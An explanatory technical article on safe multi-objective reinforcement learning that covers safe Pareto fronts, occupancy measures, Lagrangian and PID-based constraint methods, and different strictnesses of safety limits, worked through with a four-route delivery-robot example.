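# Pareto-optimal policies under hard safety constraints in multi-objective reinforcement learning

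## What is a Pareto-optimal policy when some policies are forbidden?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or its control program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the textbook form, the reward is a single number, but many practical tasks don't fit that form. A legged robot, for example, should walk fast and use little energy, but these aims conflict. It must also stay upright, even if that makes it slower. Safe (or constrained) multi-objective reinforcement learning is the study of such tasks, which have several rewards to maximise and limits on harm that every acceptable behaviour must respect.

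With several rewards, there is usually no single best policy. The common substitute is Pareto optimality, an idea that goes back to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no alternative does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. When some policies are forbidden, each allowed policy is compared only with the other allowed ones, so a policy that wasn't Pareto-optimal before can become so.

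### States, actions, rewards and costs

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a particular position and battery charge, and takes an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state, and randomised otherwise. Each step yields a reward, and the policy's expected return, or value, is the expected sum of the rewards over a whole run.

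A multi-objective Markov decision process differs from an ordinary one only in that its reward is a vector with one entry per objective (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*). In one of the paper's cases, the operator of a water reservoir might receive separate rewards for power produced, irrigation water supplied and floods avoided. The value of a policy is therefore also a vector.

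The remaining ingredient is the cost, a signal that measures harm or resource use. Each cost comes with a limit, the most that its expected total may reach. Adding costs and limits to the vector reward gives the constrained multi-objective Markov decision process, which Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, H, P, \mathbf{r}, \mathbf{c}, \rho).$$

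Here $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are finite sets of states and actions, $H$ is the number of steps in a run, $P$ holds the transition probabilities and $\rho$ the probabilities of the starting states. The vector $\mathbf{r} = (r_1, \dots, r_m)$ collects $m$ rewards and $\mathbf{c} = (c_1, \dots, c_n)$ collects $n$ costs, with limits $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$. The task is

$$\max_{\pi}\; V^r_1(\pi), \dots, V^r_m(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^c_j(\pi) \le \tau_j \;\text{ for } j = 1, \dots, n,$$

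where $V^r_i(\pi)$ is the expected total of reward $i$ under policy $\pi$ and $V^c_j(\pi)$ the expected total of cost $j$. A policy that meets all $n$ limits is a safe policy, and $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of them. "Safe" in this sense refers to an average over many runs, and stricter senses exist.

Some authors let the process run forever and either multiply a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below one, or take the average reward per step. The definitions below work the same way in all three settings. *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the model reduces to ordinary safe reinforcement learning when there is only one reward, and to ordinary multi-objective reinforcement learning when there are no costs.

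### Dominance

Maximising several numbers at once requires a way to compare vectors, and dominance is one such way. A policy $\pi'$ dominates $\pi$ if $V^r_i(\pi') \ge V^r_i(\pi)$ for every objective $i$ and $V^r_i(\pi') > V^r_i(\pi)$ for at least one. Dominance leaves many pairs of policies unranked because each policy is better on some objective. Ranking them requires information about how much each objective matters, usually in the form of a scalarization, a formula that turns the vector into one number.

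A policy is Pareto-optimal if no policy dominates it, and the value vectors of all such policies make up the Pareto front. For the constrained problem, Li and colleagues compare only policies in $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$. A safe policy is safe Pareto-optimal if no other *safe* policy dominates it, and the value vectors of all such policies make up the safe Pareto front.

The same idea goes by other names. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, call such policies constrained-Pareto optimal and credit the notion to Miettinen (1999). Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Balanced*, use the term "safe Pareto frontier". Both printed definitions contain a slip. Kim and colleagues omit the strict inequality, so that, read literally, every policy dominates itself and the front is empty. Gu and colleagues have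 the inequality pointing the wrong way for rewards that are to be maximized. The surrounding text makes clear that both mean the definition above.

### A delivery robot with four routes

Suppose a delivery robot drives one of four routes each day. Each route has an expected number of deliveries, an amount of battery charge saved and a probability of a collision. The owner accepts a collision risk of at most 0.05 a day.

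| Route | Deliveries | Battery saved | Collision risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 4 | 0.20 | no |
| M | 6 | 3 | 0.05 | yes, just |
| P | 3 | 5 | 0.01 | yes |
| S | 2 | 8 | 0 | yes |

This is about the smallest possible constrained multi-objective Markov decision process. It has one state (the depot), four actions, one step per run, two rewards and one cost. The cost is 1 on a day with a collision and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the collision probability.

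We first consider a robot that chooses one route and drives it every day. Ignoring collisions, F dominates M because it makes more deliveries (10 against 6) and saves more battery (4 against 3). In every other pair, neither route dominates. F delivers more than P and S but saves less battery than either, and P delivers more than S but saves less battery. The ordinary Pareto front is therefore {F, P, S}.

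The limit rules out F. Of the remaining routes, M does best on deliveries, S does best on battery, and P is in between on both, so none dominates another. The safe Pareto front is {M, P, S}.

### Why deleting the unsafe policies is not enough

A safe policy can be lost if one computes the ordinary Pareto front with an existing method and only then removes the policies that break a limit. For the robot, the ordinary front is {F, P, S}, and deleting the forbidden route F leaves {P, S}. Route M is missing because F dominates it, even though M is safe and makes twice as many deliveries as the better of P and S.

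Li and colleagues state that a policy can be Pareto-optimal among the safe policies even though some unsafe policy dominates it, so removing unsafe policies from the ordinary front does not in general yield the safe front. This is clear with a single objective. If only deliveries counted, the ordinary optimum would be F, and removing it would leave no policy, although M is the best safe one.

Deleting the unsafe policies from the ordinary Pareto front leaves only policies that belong on the safe front, because no policy, safe or unsafe, dominates them. But it misses the safe policies that only unsafe policies dominate, and these may be a few of the policies on the safe front or all of them.

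One can fix the shortcut by keeping collision risk in the comparison until after the deletion, as a third column in which lower is better. F then no longer dominates M, because M has less risk. All four routes survive the first stage, and deleting F leaves {M, P, S}. Larger problems need a second dominance check on the original objectives alone, since some policies will have survived only because of their low risk. This method requires computing a larger front, with one more dimension for each constrained quantity.

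Whether a policy is safe Pareto-optimal also depends on the limit. The same policy M drops off the front if the robot's limit rises to 0.20, because F is then allowed and dominates M, or if the limit falls to 0.04, because M is then forbidden.

### Occupancy measures

If the robot can choose its route at random each day, the four isolated points become a solid region. We can describe this region using the occupancy measure, which gives how often a policy is expected to take each action in each state.

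For the robot the occupancy measure is just four numbers $f, m, p, s$, the shares of days on which it drives each route. They are non-negative and add up to one. The averages follow directly:

- deliveries: $10f + 6m + 3p + 2s$
- battery saved: $4f + 3m + 5p + 8s$
- collision risk: $0.20f + 0.05m + 0.01p$

All three are linear, meaning that each share enters multiplied by a constant and nothing else.

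In a longer task, let $\theta_h(s,a)$ be the probability that at step $h$ the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The value for objective $i$ is then

$$V^r_i = \sum_{h,s,a} r_{i,h}(s,a)\,\theta_h(s,a),$$

and each expected cost has the same form, with $c_{j,h}$ in place of $r_{i,h}$. Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure. The entries must be non-negative, and those for the first step must match the starting probabilities $\rho$. After that, whatever probability flows into a state must flow out of it again:

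$$\sum_{s,a} \theta_h(s,a)\,P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{a'} \theta_{h+1}(s',a').$$

Li and colleagues prove, by induction over the steps, that these conditions are also sufficient. Given any table that meets them, one recovers a policy by dividing:

$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{\theta_h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \theta_h(s,a')}.$$

If the denominator is zero, the agent never reaches that state, so any rule will work there. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) gives the same recipe for average and discounted rewards. We can therefore replace the search through policies with a far easier search through tables of numbers that satisfy linear conditions.

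One trap is worth knowing about. Blending two occupancy measures is not the same as blending two policies state by state, because the policies may visit a state at different rates. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, give the exact conversion for long-run averages and two deterministic policies that differ in a single state. To obtain a share $b$ of policy 1's occupancy measure and $1-b$ of policy 2's, the agent must take policy 1's action in that state with probability

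$$\alpha = \frac{b\,\nu_1}{b\,\nu_1 + (1-b)\,\nu_2},$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the fractions of time that the two policies spend there. If policy 1 is in the state 60% of the time and policy 2 only 20%, an even blend ($b = 1/2$) requires a probability of 0.75. The robot has only one state, so for it the two kinds of blending coincide.

### The shape of the safe value set

With randomised policies and limits on expected cost, the value vectors that safe policies can reach form a convex polytope, a bounded region with finitely many flat sides that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Li and colleagues prove this using occupancy measures. Finitely many linear conditions define the set of all occupancy measures, and the set is bounded, so it is a convex polytope. Each cost limit adds one linear inequality, so the occupancy measures that meet every limit also form a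 convex polytope. The values are linear in the occupancy measure, and a linear map turns a convex polytope into a convex polytope. Li and colleagues also assume Slater's condition, that some policy meets every limit with room to spare. In this proof, the assumption only ensures that at least one safe policy exists. In the robot example, one does, because Route S has no collision risk.

Without the limit, the robot's value set is a quadrilateral with corners F, M, P and S. Its front is the straight edge from F (10, 4) to S (2, 8). Route P is no longer on it, since a robot that drives F on a quarter of days and S on the rest averages

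$$\tfrac14(10, 4) + \tfrac34(2, 8) = (4, 7),$$

which beats P's (3, 5) on both objectives.

With the limit restored, F may take up at most a quarter of days in a mixture of F and S, because the mixture's collision risk is 0.20 times the share of F. The robot can therefore go no farther along that edge than (4, 7). The safe value set is a new quadrilateral with corners M (6, 3), (4, 7), S (2, 8) and P (3, 5), and its front runs from M through (4, 7) to S. An extra delivery uses half a unit of battery between S and (4, 7), but two units between (4, 7) and M, where the whole risk allowance is already in use.

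Deleting unsafe policies from the ordinary front still gives the wrong answer when policies can be randomised. Removing the unsafe mixtures leaves the stretch from (4, 7) to S, but the constrained front also includes the stretch between (4, 7) and M. A planner who relied on the shortened front would conclude that the robot can average at most four deliveries a day within the limit, when it can average six.

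The corner at (4, 7) is also new in that no deterministic policy reaches it. In problems without limits, every corner of the value set comes from some deterministic policy. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) proved this for discounted rewards in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, and Luo and Pappas proved it for long-run averages. A limit can cut through the middle of an edge and create a corner that can only be reached by randomizing. Little randomization is needed, though. For problems with one reward and several constraints, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that some optimal policy needs at most one action per constraint beyond those of a deterministic policy. At (4, 7) there is one constraint, and the robot uses F in addition to S.

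How far the polytope applies depends on whether randomising is acceptable. The robot at (4, 7) has an average collision risk of 0.05, but on one day in four it drives a route with a risk of 0.20. If the owner insists on 0.05 every day, F is forbidden and the front shrinks to the straight line from M to S, which at four deliveries saves 5.5 units of battery instead of 7. Randomising can also be objectionable in itself. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) mentions the choice of a patient's treatment as an example. If the robot has to commit to one route permanently, the value set is again three separate points, and P returns to the front. Li and colleagues note that their convexity result needs randomised policies, and they leave deterministic policy classes to future work.

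A fixed schedule can sometimes replace the coin flip. Roijers and colleagues describe a 1982 example by White with one state and three actions, worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two actions dominates always taking the third once the discount factor exceeds 0.5, though the third looks Pareto-optimal if the agent must always take the same action. The robot could likewise drive F every fourth day and reach the same long-run average of (4, 7).

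### Two traditions and their meeting

Research on constraints and research on multiple objectives developed separately. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) is the standard reference on constrained decision processes. Altman considered a controller that minimises one cost while keeping others under their limits. He characterised the achievable occupancy measures and performance vectors, and so reduced the problem to a linear program, which optimises a linear function under linear conditions. The geometry in the previous pages comes from that work.

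Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning concentrated on the Pareto front and how people choose from it. Its main introductions are the survey by Roijers and colleagues and the later guide by Hayes and colleagues. Roijers and colleagues describe variants with constraints and note that a policy that breaks a constraint ranks below every policy that meets them all, but these variants are not their focus. An earlier approach, which *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) traces to Gábor and colleagues in 1998, partly combines constraints with multiple objectives by optimising one objective while holding the others to thresholds. This leaves only one objective free, so there is no front to choose from. The terminology can also confuse, because in *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective and Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019), "multi-objective"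 means finding a policy that satisfies a set of constraints, with no trade-off among free objectives.

Two papers combined constrained and multi-objective reinforcement learning in 2021. *Offline Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Pessimistic Dual Value Iteration* (Wu et al., 2021) gave guarantees for learning from a fixed set of recorded data. Kim and colleagues credit *A Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Huang, Abdolmaleki, Vezzani et al., Conference on Robot Learning, 2021) with introducing the joint problem. Huang and colleagues treated the costs as objectives alongside the reward, and had the agent learn how much weight to give each so that the policy stayed within its limits.

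## Why is safety set as a limit and not weighed as one more objective?

Huang and colleagues treated costs as objectives, which suggests the simpler plan of subtracting a penalty from the reward for each collision and dropping the limit. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then maximise the single number that remains. This sometimes works, but the designer has to find the right penalty, which depends on almost everything else in the problem, and in some problems no penalty is enough.

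### A fixed price for collisions

For one cost and a preference vector $w$, which says how much each objective matters, the penalty approach maximises

$$V_w(\pi) - \lambda V^c(\pi), \qquad V_w(\pi) = \sum_i w_i V^r_i(\pi),$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed price per unit of cost. Suppose the robot's owner cares equally about deliveries and battery, so that a route's score is the mean of the two.

| Route | Score | At price 5 | At price 10 | At price 20 |
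|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| M | 4.5 | 4.25 | 4 | 3.5 |
| P | 4 | 3.95 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| S | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

F is best when the penalty weight on risk is below 10, and S is best when it is above 10. The best policy within the limit is the mixture at (4, 7), which uses F on a quarter of days and scores 5.5 before any penalty. A weight slightly below 10 therefore selects F, which carries four times the permitted risk, and a weight slightly above 10 selects S, which uses none of the risk allowance. At exactly 10, F, S and every mixture of the two score 5 after the penalty, so the penalized score can't identify the right mixture.

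A fixed penalty can work for other preferences. If deliveries carry three quarters of the weight, F scores 8.5, M 5.25, and P and S 3.5 each. The best safe policy is then M, and any penalty between about 21.7 and 35 selects it. But a penalty of 10, the break-even point for equal weights, would make the robot follow F every day. Kim and colleagues point out that each preference vector needs its own penalty, and there are infinitely many such vectors.

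The penalty weight on safety violations also depends on the units of reward. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best safe policy unchanged but raises the weight it requires tenfold. A weight also doesn't carry over well from one task to another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of eight weights, from 0.3 to 1,000, in five simulated environments. The selection rule picked the weight with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce the reward. That weight was 0.3 in two environments, 1 in another and 10 in a fourth. In the fifth, no weight met the rule.

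A safety limit is easier to state than a weight, because "at most 0.05 collisions a day" is in terms the owner understands. The algorithm then finds how heavily to penalize collisions to meet that limit.

### The Lagrangian

The standard way to find it starts from the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V_w(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(V^c(\pi) - \tau\bigr), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

with one such term for each cost if there are several. The price $\lambda$ is now called a Lagrange multiplier. Imagine that the agent picks a policy and an opponent then picks the price that makes $L$ as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can push $L$ down without bound by raising the price. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent's best choice leaves $L = V_w(\pi)$. The agent's best first move is therefore the best safe policy:

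$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi,\lambda) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}} V_w(\pi).$$

The dual problem reverses the order. The opponent first chooses a nonnegative multiplier $\lambda$, and the agent responds with the best policy for it, giving $d(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$. This is never below the best safe value, because a safe policy incurs no penalty and may receive a bonus for unused allowance. The duality gap is the difference between the smallest $d(\lambda)$ and the best safe value. When the gap is zero and an optimal safe policy and an optimal multiplier both exist, they form a saddle point, where neither player gains by changing only their own choice.

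For the robot with equal weights, the agent chooses F when $\lambda$ is below 10, so $d(\lambda) = 7 - 0.15\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 10, it chooses S, so $d(\lambda) = 5 + 0.05\lambda$. The two lines meet at $\lambda = 10$, where $d$ reaches its minimum of $5 + 10 \times 0.05 = 5.5$. This equals the best safe value, so the gap is zero.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that this holds for constrained decision processes in general, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy is strictly safe. This isn't obvious, because a policy's value is not a concave function of its action probabilities. The proof shows that the best achievable value is nevertheless a concave function of the limits. Blending the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits gives a policy that meets the blended limit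 and earns the blended value, so the best value at that limit is at least as high. A standard theorem then implies that the duality gap is zero. In the robot's case, the best value is $5 + 10\tau$ for limits up to 0.20 and 7 beyond that. The slope below 0.20, which is 10, is the multiplier, and it measures how much value the owner would gain per unit of additional permitted risk.

The result depends on the robot being able to blend routes. If it must always take the same route, its best safe score is S's 5, but the dual value is still 5.5, leaving a gap of 0.5. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives another exception, in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie within a range and the policy must allow for the worst case. The gap in its example disappears when the range shrinks to a single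 value.

Neural networks can't represent every policy exactly, but Paternain and colleagues showed that if a network can come within $\epsilon$ of any policy, the loss in the dual value is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. They tested this on a grid where the short way to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. The duality gap nearly vanished when they solved exactly for the best policy at each value of the Lagrange multiplier, and it shrank more slowly when they took single policy-gradient steps instead. Coarser policies had larger gaps, and the coarsest never learned the task. They acknowledge that most networks used in practice output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action distribution, so they are not universal approximators in the sense the theorem requires.

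### Why the right price does not give the policy

A zero gap means that the right weights give the right *value*, but not necessarily the right policy, as the tie between F and S showed. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers, centres on this problem. In its example, an agent moves between a base and two sites. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem. But if time at the base has a weight of 1 and time at either site has a lower weight, the best policy spends half its time at the base. If one site's weight is above 1 and above the other site's, the best policy stays there forever. The coin toss maximises the weighted reward only when all three weights are 1, and then every other policy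 does too.

Such ties are common because the best policy under a safety limit often has to randomise. When a fixed penalty weight replaces the limit, some deterministic policy is optimal. A weight that also makes the randomised policy optimal must therefore produce a tie between the two.

Ties affect the usual learning rule too. After each round, the algorithm raises the price if the cost was over the limit and lowers it if the cost was under:

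$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(V^c(\pi_k) - \tau)\bigr\}.$$

Methods that alternate this step with improvements to the policy are called primal-dual methods. Suppose the step size $\eta$ is 20, the multiplier on risk starts at 9.5 and the robot always drives the best route for the current multiplier. It drives F, whose excess risk of 0.15 raises the multiplier to 12.5. It then drives S three times, and each time the multiplier falls by 1, which brings it back to 9.5. The robot drives F one day in four, which is exactly the right share, so on average it does as well as the best safe policy. But no single step produces that policy. An engineer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either F every day or S every day.

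Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If some policy meets every limit with room to spare and the cost estimates are unbiased, the actions taken as the algorithm runs meet every limit on average over the long run, with probability one. The average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size.

One remedy is to average the policies from training by keeping them all and drawing one at random for each run. With neural networks, this means storing many networks, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their policies.

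Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proposed state augmentation instead. They train one policy that takes the current Lagrange multipliers (the weights on the requirements) as an extra input, and they keep updating the multipliers after training ends. The multipliers record how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. In their larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the four requirements. The guarantee still covers only long-run averages, so the robot would keep driving F on about one day in four.

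An entropy bonus, a small reward for randomness, breaks the tie in another way. With a bonus of weight $\alpha$, the robot's best policy gives each route a share proportional to $\exp(\text{penalised score}/\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and a penalty weight of about 10.55, the robot drives F on a quarter of days and S on almost all the others, so a single fixed penalty weight now yields nearly the right policy. But the penalty weight has to be very accurate, because at 10 the robot drives F half the time, at twice the permitted risk.

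Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the continuous penalty weight with an opponent who has finitely many moves. They turned the objective into another requirement, a minimum score, and let the opponent pick which requirement counts. If the minimum is 5.5, the robot needs F on at least a quarter of days to reach the score and on at most a quarter to stay within the risk limit, so it must choose F on exactly a quarter of days. They proved that a version of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, converges to the solution of such games. The designer has to search for the highest minimum score that can be reached.

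### Keeping the price steady

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy changes slowly and cost estimates are noisy, so the cycles become long swings above and below the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed the delay in one primal-dual run on the three-place example. The Lagrange multiplier passed its switching point at about step 382,000 and kept climbing, but the policy did not switch until about step 390,000.

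Stooke and colleagues recognised the learning rule as integral control, a technique from control engineering that responds only to the accumulated error and tends to overshoot. They added the two other terms of the widely used PID controller:

$$\lambda = \max\{0,\; K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D \partial\}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess over the limit, $I$ is the running total of the excess (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The first term responds at once to a violation, and the last counters a rise in cost while it is happening. They tested the method on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. For a four-legged robot pressing buttons, the proportional term damped the swings at cost limits from 50 to 200. A larger $K_I$ alone also removed them, but the multiplier on the cost then jumped between extremes and the final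 reward fell. They also rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, after which learning hardly changed when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1 or 10.

Later results are less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and the plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. When *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) varied only the derivative gain $K_D$, the violation rate in one task was 51% at a gain of 1 and 99.8% at 0.001. With several constraints, *LOCU* (2026) found that only a narrow range of settings tracked the limits at all steadily. All three papers propose competing methods, so there was little reason to look for the best PID settings. Still, a designer who adopts PID to avoid tuning a penalty weight may end up tuning three gains.

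Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the problem to the Lagrangian. For a fixed policy, the Lagrange multiplier that minimises $L$ is zero while the cost is under the limit and jumps to its highest allowed value as soon as the cost exceeds it. They add a quadratic term and give more weight to the costs of high-scoring runs, so the multiplier changes smoothly and can start rising before the average cost reaches the limit. On HASARD, a benchmark of tasks seen through a first-person camera, their method beat the human baseline's mean reward in 6 of 18 settings and stayed within the cost budget in all six. Their theory bounds how far the final policy can exceed the limit, but this bound is generally not zero.

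### LP3

Huang and colleagues' method is called LP3, for Learning Preferences and Policies in Parallel. It lets a designer choose the rule that learns the weights separately from the rule that optimises the policy. If the designer uses a weighted sum for the policy and the multiplier update above for the weights, LP3 becomes the ordinary Lagrangian method and has the same ties.

Other choices lead to new algorithms. Gu and colleagues describe a version in which the weights control how far each objective may move the policy in one update. Multiplying a reward by ten then has no effect, so the units of the rewards don't matter. Huang and colleagues report that some of the new combinations outperform existing approaches. One learns a set of policies that satisfy the constraints, for designers who don't yet know the exact limit.

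LP3 took longer to train than three other methods in at least one comparison. Kim and colleagues trained all four on the same simulated navigation task, using the same computer. LP3 took about 24 hours, their own method took 17.5, and the other two took just under 17.

LP3 treats costs as objectives, but it differs from the penalty approach because a human sets the limits, and the limits determine the weights. Gu and colleagues object that LP3 relaxes hard constraints into objectives. This is true during training, since the weights react only after a violation.

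### The case for graded safety

One weakness of a limit is that it does not reward a policy for being safer than required. The robot's best policy under equal weights uses the entire risk allowance, even though the owner might be willing to give up half a point to avoid collisions altogether.

Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, treat safety as a graded objective throughout. Their algorithm, SORL, trains a second network to estimate the discounted probability of a future failure, shrinks positive rewards as that probability rises, and gives a large penalty when a failure occurs. They prove that safe actions always rank above unsafe ones if $\Delta$ is positive, where $\Delta$ is roughly the worst return from staying safe minus the best return from a run that ends in failure. They call $\Delta$ the aggressiveness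 parameter because the agent favours performance more as $\Delta$ gets closer to zero.

They compared SORL with six other methods on seven simulated robot tasks and report considerably fewer violations and higher or competitive returns. They present it as a way to avoid tuning a safety threshold, yet they tuned $\Delta$ for each task. More aggressive settings reduced violations for a two-legged walker but increased them for a four-legged robot. The proof also assumes that chance plays no part in whether a state is a failure. Chance does play a part on the robot's roads, and a penalty large enough to rule out all avoidable risk would keep the robot on S.

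In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert defend graded trade-offs more broadly, arguing that when an agent has many objectives, each can limit the excesses of the others, especially if losses count for more than equal gains. On a toy problem about carrying breakable bottles, their flexible trade-off learned faster than an agent that first secured a threshold level of safety and only then pursued performance. This is evidence against that kind of threshold, but the experiment did not test limits on expected cost with learned penalty weights. They also admit that there is no settled way to put the objectives on a common scale, so the problem of how to weigh safety against performance remains.

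A commenter on their essay asked whether this was just single-objective learning with a more complicated objective, but saw practical advantages in keeping the objectives separate, since people can inspect them and change the trade-off while the system is running. The question is part of a wider dispute. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising one scalar reward could account for the abilities associated with intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that some aspects of intelligence need explicitly multi-objective rewards, and that relying on a scalar would make advanced systems unacceptably risky.

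The mathematics of constraints resolves only a narrow part of this dispute. As the ties showed, no scalar reward that depends only on the current state and action can make a randomised policy the *only* optimum. But if the state also records past shortfalls, as in state augmentation, ordinary scalar learning can train a policy that meets the limits over time. The stronger reason for limits is practical, because people can often say how much harm they will accept but rarely know in advance which penalty weight will produce that level.

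### When no policy meets the limits

A limit can also be impossible to meet. Suppose roadworks close S and the owner lowers the risk limit to 0.005. The safest remaining route, P, has a risk of 0.01, so the multiplier on risk rises every round. Paternain and colleagues note that the multiplier is infinite when the problem has no solution. As it grows, risk outweighs everything else and the robot settles on P. For a single limit, that is a sensible fallback, and the multiplier's continued rise is a useful warning that the limit may be impossible to meet.

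Conflicting limits are more dangerous. Suppose S is open again and the owner demands at least 7 deliveries a day at a risk of at most 0.05, but the robot can average at most 6 at that risk. If the algorithm updates both Lagrange multipliers with the same step size, both grow without bound, and in the long run the robot minimises the sum of the squared violations. Before squaring, one missing delivery counts as 1 and an excess risk of 0.05 counts as only 0.05, so the robot exceeds the risk limit to get close to the delivery target. It drives F on about a quarter of days and M on the rest, averaging almost 7 deliveries at a risk of nearly 0.09. If the owner had expressed risk as collisions per 1,000 days, the robot would have driven M almost every day and missed the delivery target instead.

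That decision should not depend on the units. The owner can rank the requirements, as lexicographic methods do, or make only the safety requirement a limit and leave the rest as objectives. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) used the second approach, with learned penalty weights on the plant's operating constraints. Early in training, the controller followed electricity demand closely and broke the constraints. As the penalty weights rose, it learned to satisfy the constraints and followed demand when that was feasible. It also had a lower violation rate than versions with fixed penalty weights.

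## How strict is a hard constraint?

Researchers use "hard" for different requirements. When Gu and colleagues objected that LP3 relaxes hard constraints, they meant limits on expected cost, which a robot can meet while occasionally having a terrible run. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, call such limits soft and reserve "hard" for conditions that hold at every step. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven common formulations. The choice of formulation determines which policies count as safe, and therefore which can be on the safe Pareto front.

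### Six limits of 0.05

Let $c_h$ be the cost at step $h$ and $C = \sum_h c_h$ the total over one run. Both are random because the policy and the world are random. The table shows six ways to apply a limit of 0.05 to the delivery robot.

| Kind of limit | Condition | Most deliveries | Battery saved at four deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le \tau$ | 6 | 7 |
| Average at each step | $\mathbb{E}[c_h] \le \tau_h$ for every $h$ | 6 | 7 |
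| Chance constraint | $\mathbb{P}(s_h \text{ is unsafe for some } h) \le \delta$ | 6 | 7 |
| Mean of the worst half of runs | $\mathrm{CVaR}(C) \le \tau$ | 4.125 | 5.5 |
| Bound at every visited state | $\bar c(s_h, a_h) \le w$ at every step of every possible run | 6 | 5.5 |
| Bound with probability one | $\mathbb{P}(C \le \tau) = 1$ | 2 | out of reach |

The first three rows all allow F on a quarter of days and leave the safe front unchanged. They give the same result only because the robot's day has a single step and at most one collision.

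In the fifth row, $\bar c(s,a)$ is the expected cost of action $a$ in state $s$, here the collision risk of the chosen route. As before, a limit on each day's risk bans F and leaves only the straight line from M to S. The last row limits the cost that actually occurs. A collision has cost 1, which exceeds the limit of 0.05, so no route with any risk is allowed. Only S remains, so the front is a single point and the owner's preferences no longer affect the choice.

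### Totals, steps and first violations

Limits at each step add up to a limit on the total, but not the reverse. Suppose the robot runs for a week and is allowed 0.35 expected collisions in total. If it drives F on Monday and S on the other six days, its total is 0.20, but Monday alone breaks a daily limit of 0.05. This robot loses nothing under the daily limit, because it can spread its use of F over the week by choosing between F and S at random each morning. A robot that always meets its one dangerous crossing on the third step can't spread its risk this way, so its Pareto front may shrink under per-step limits.

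Wachi and colleagues prove that one can always rewrite a limit on the total as limits at each step. But their step limits are the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy, so an owner could not write them down in advance. For example, after F on Monday, 0.15 remains for the rest of the week, while after S all 0.35 remains.

A chance constraint limits the probability that a run contains any unsafe step. If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, then this probability is also at most $\delta$, because every run with a violation contains at least one unsafe step. The reverse does not hold. A vehicle that leaves its lane in 4% of runs and stays out for ten steps each time meets a chance constraint of 0.05, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.4.

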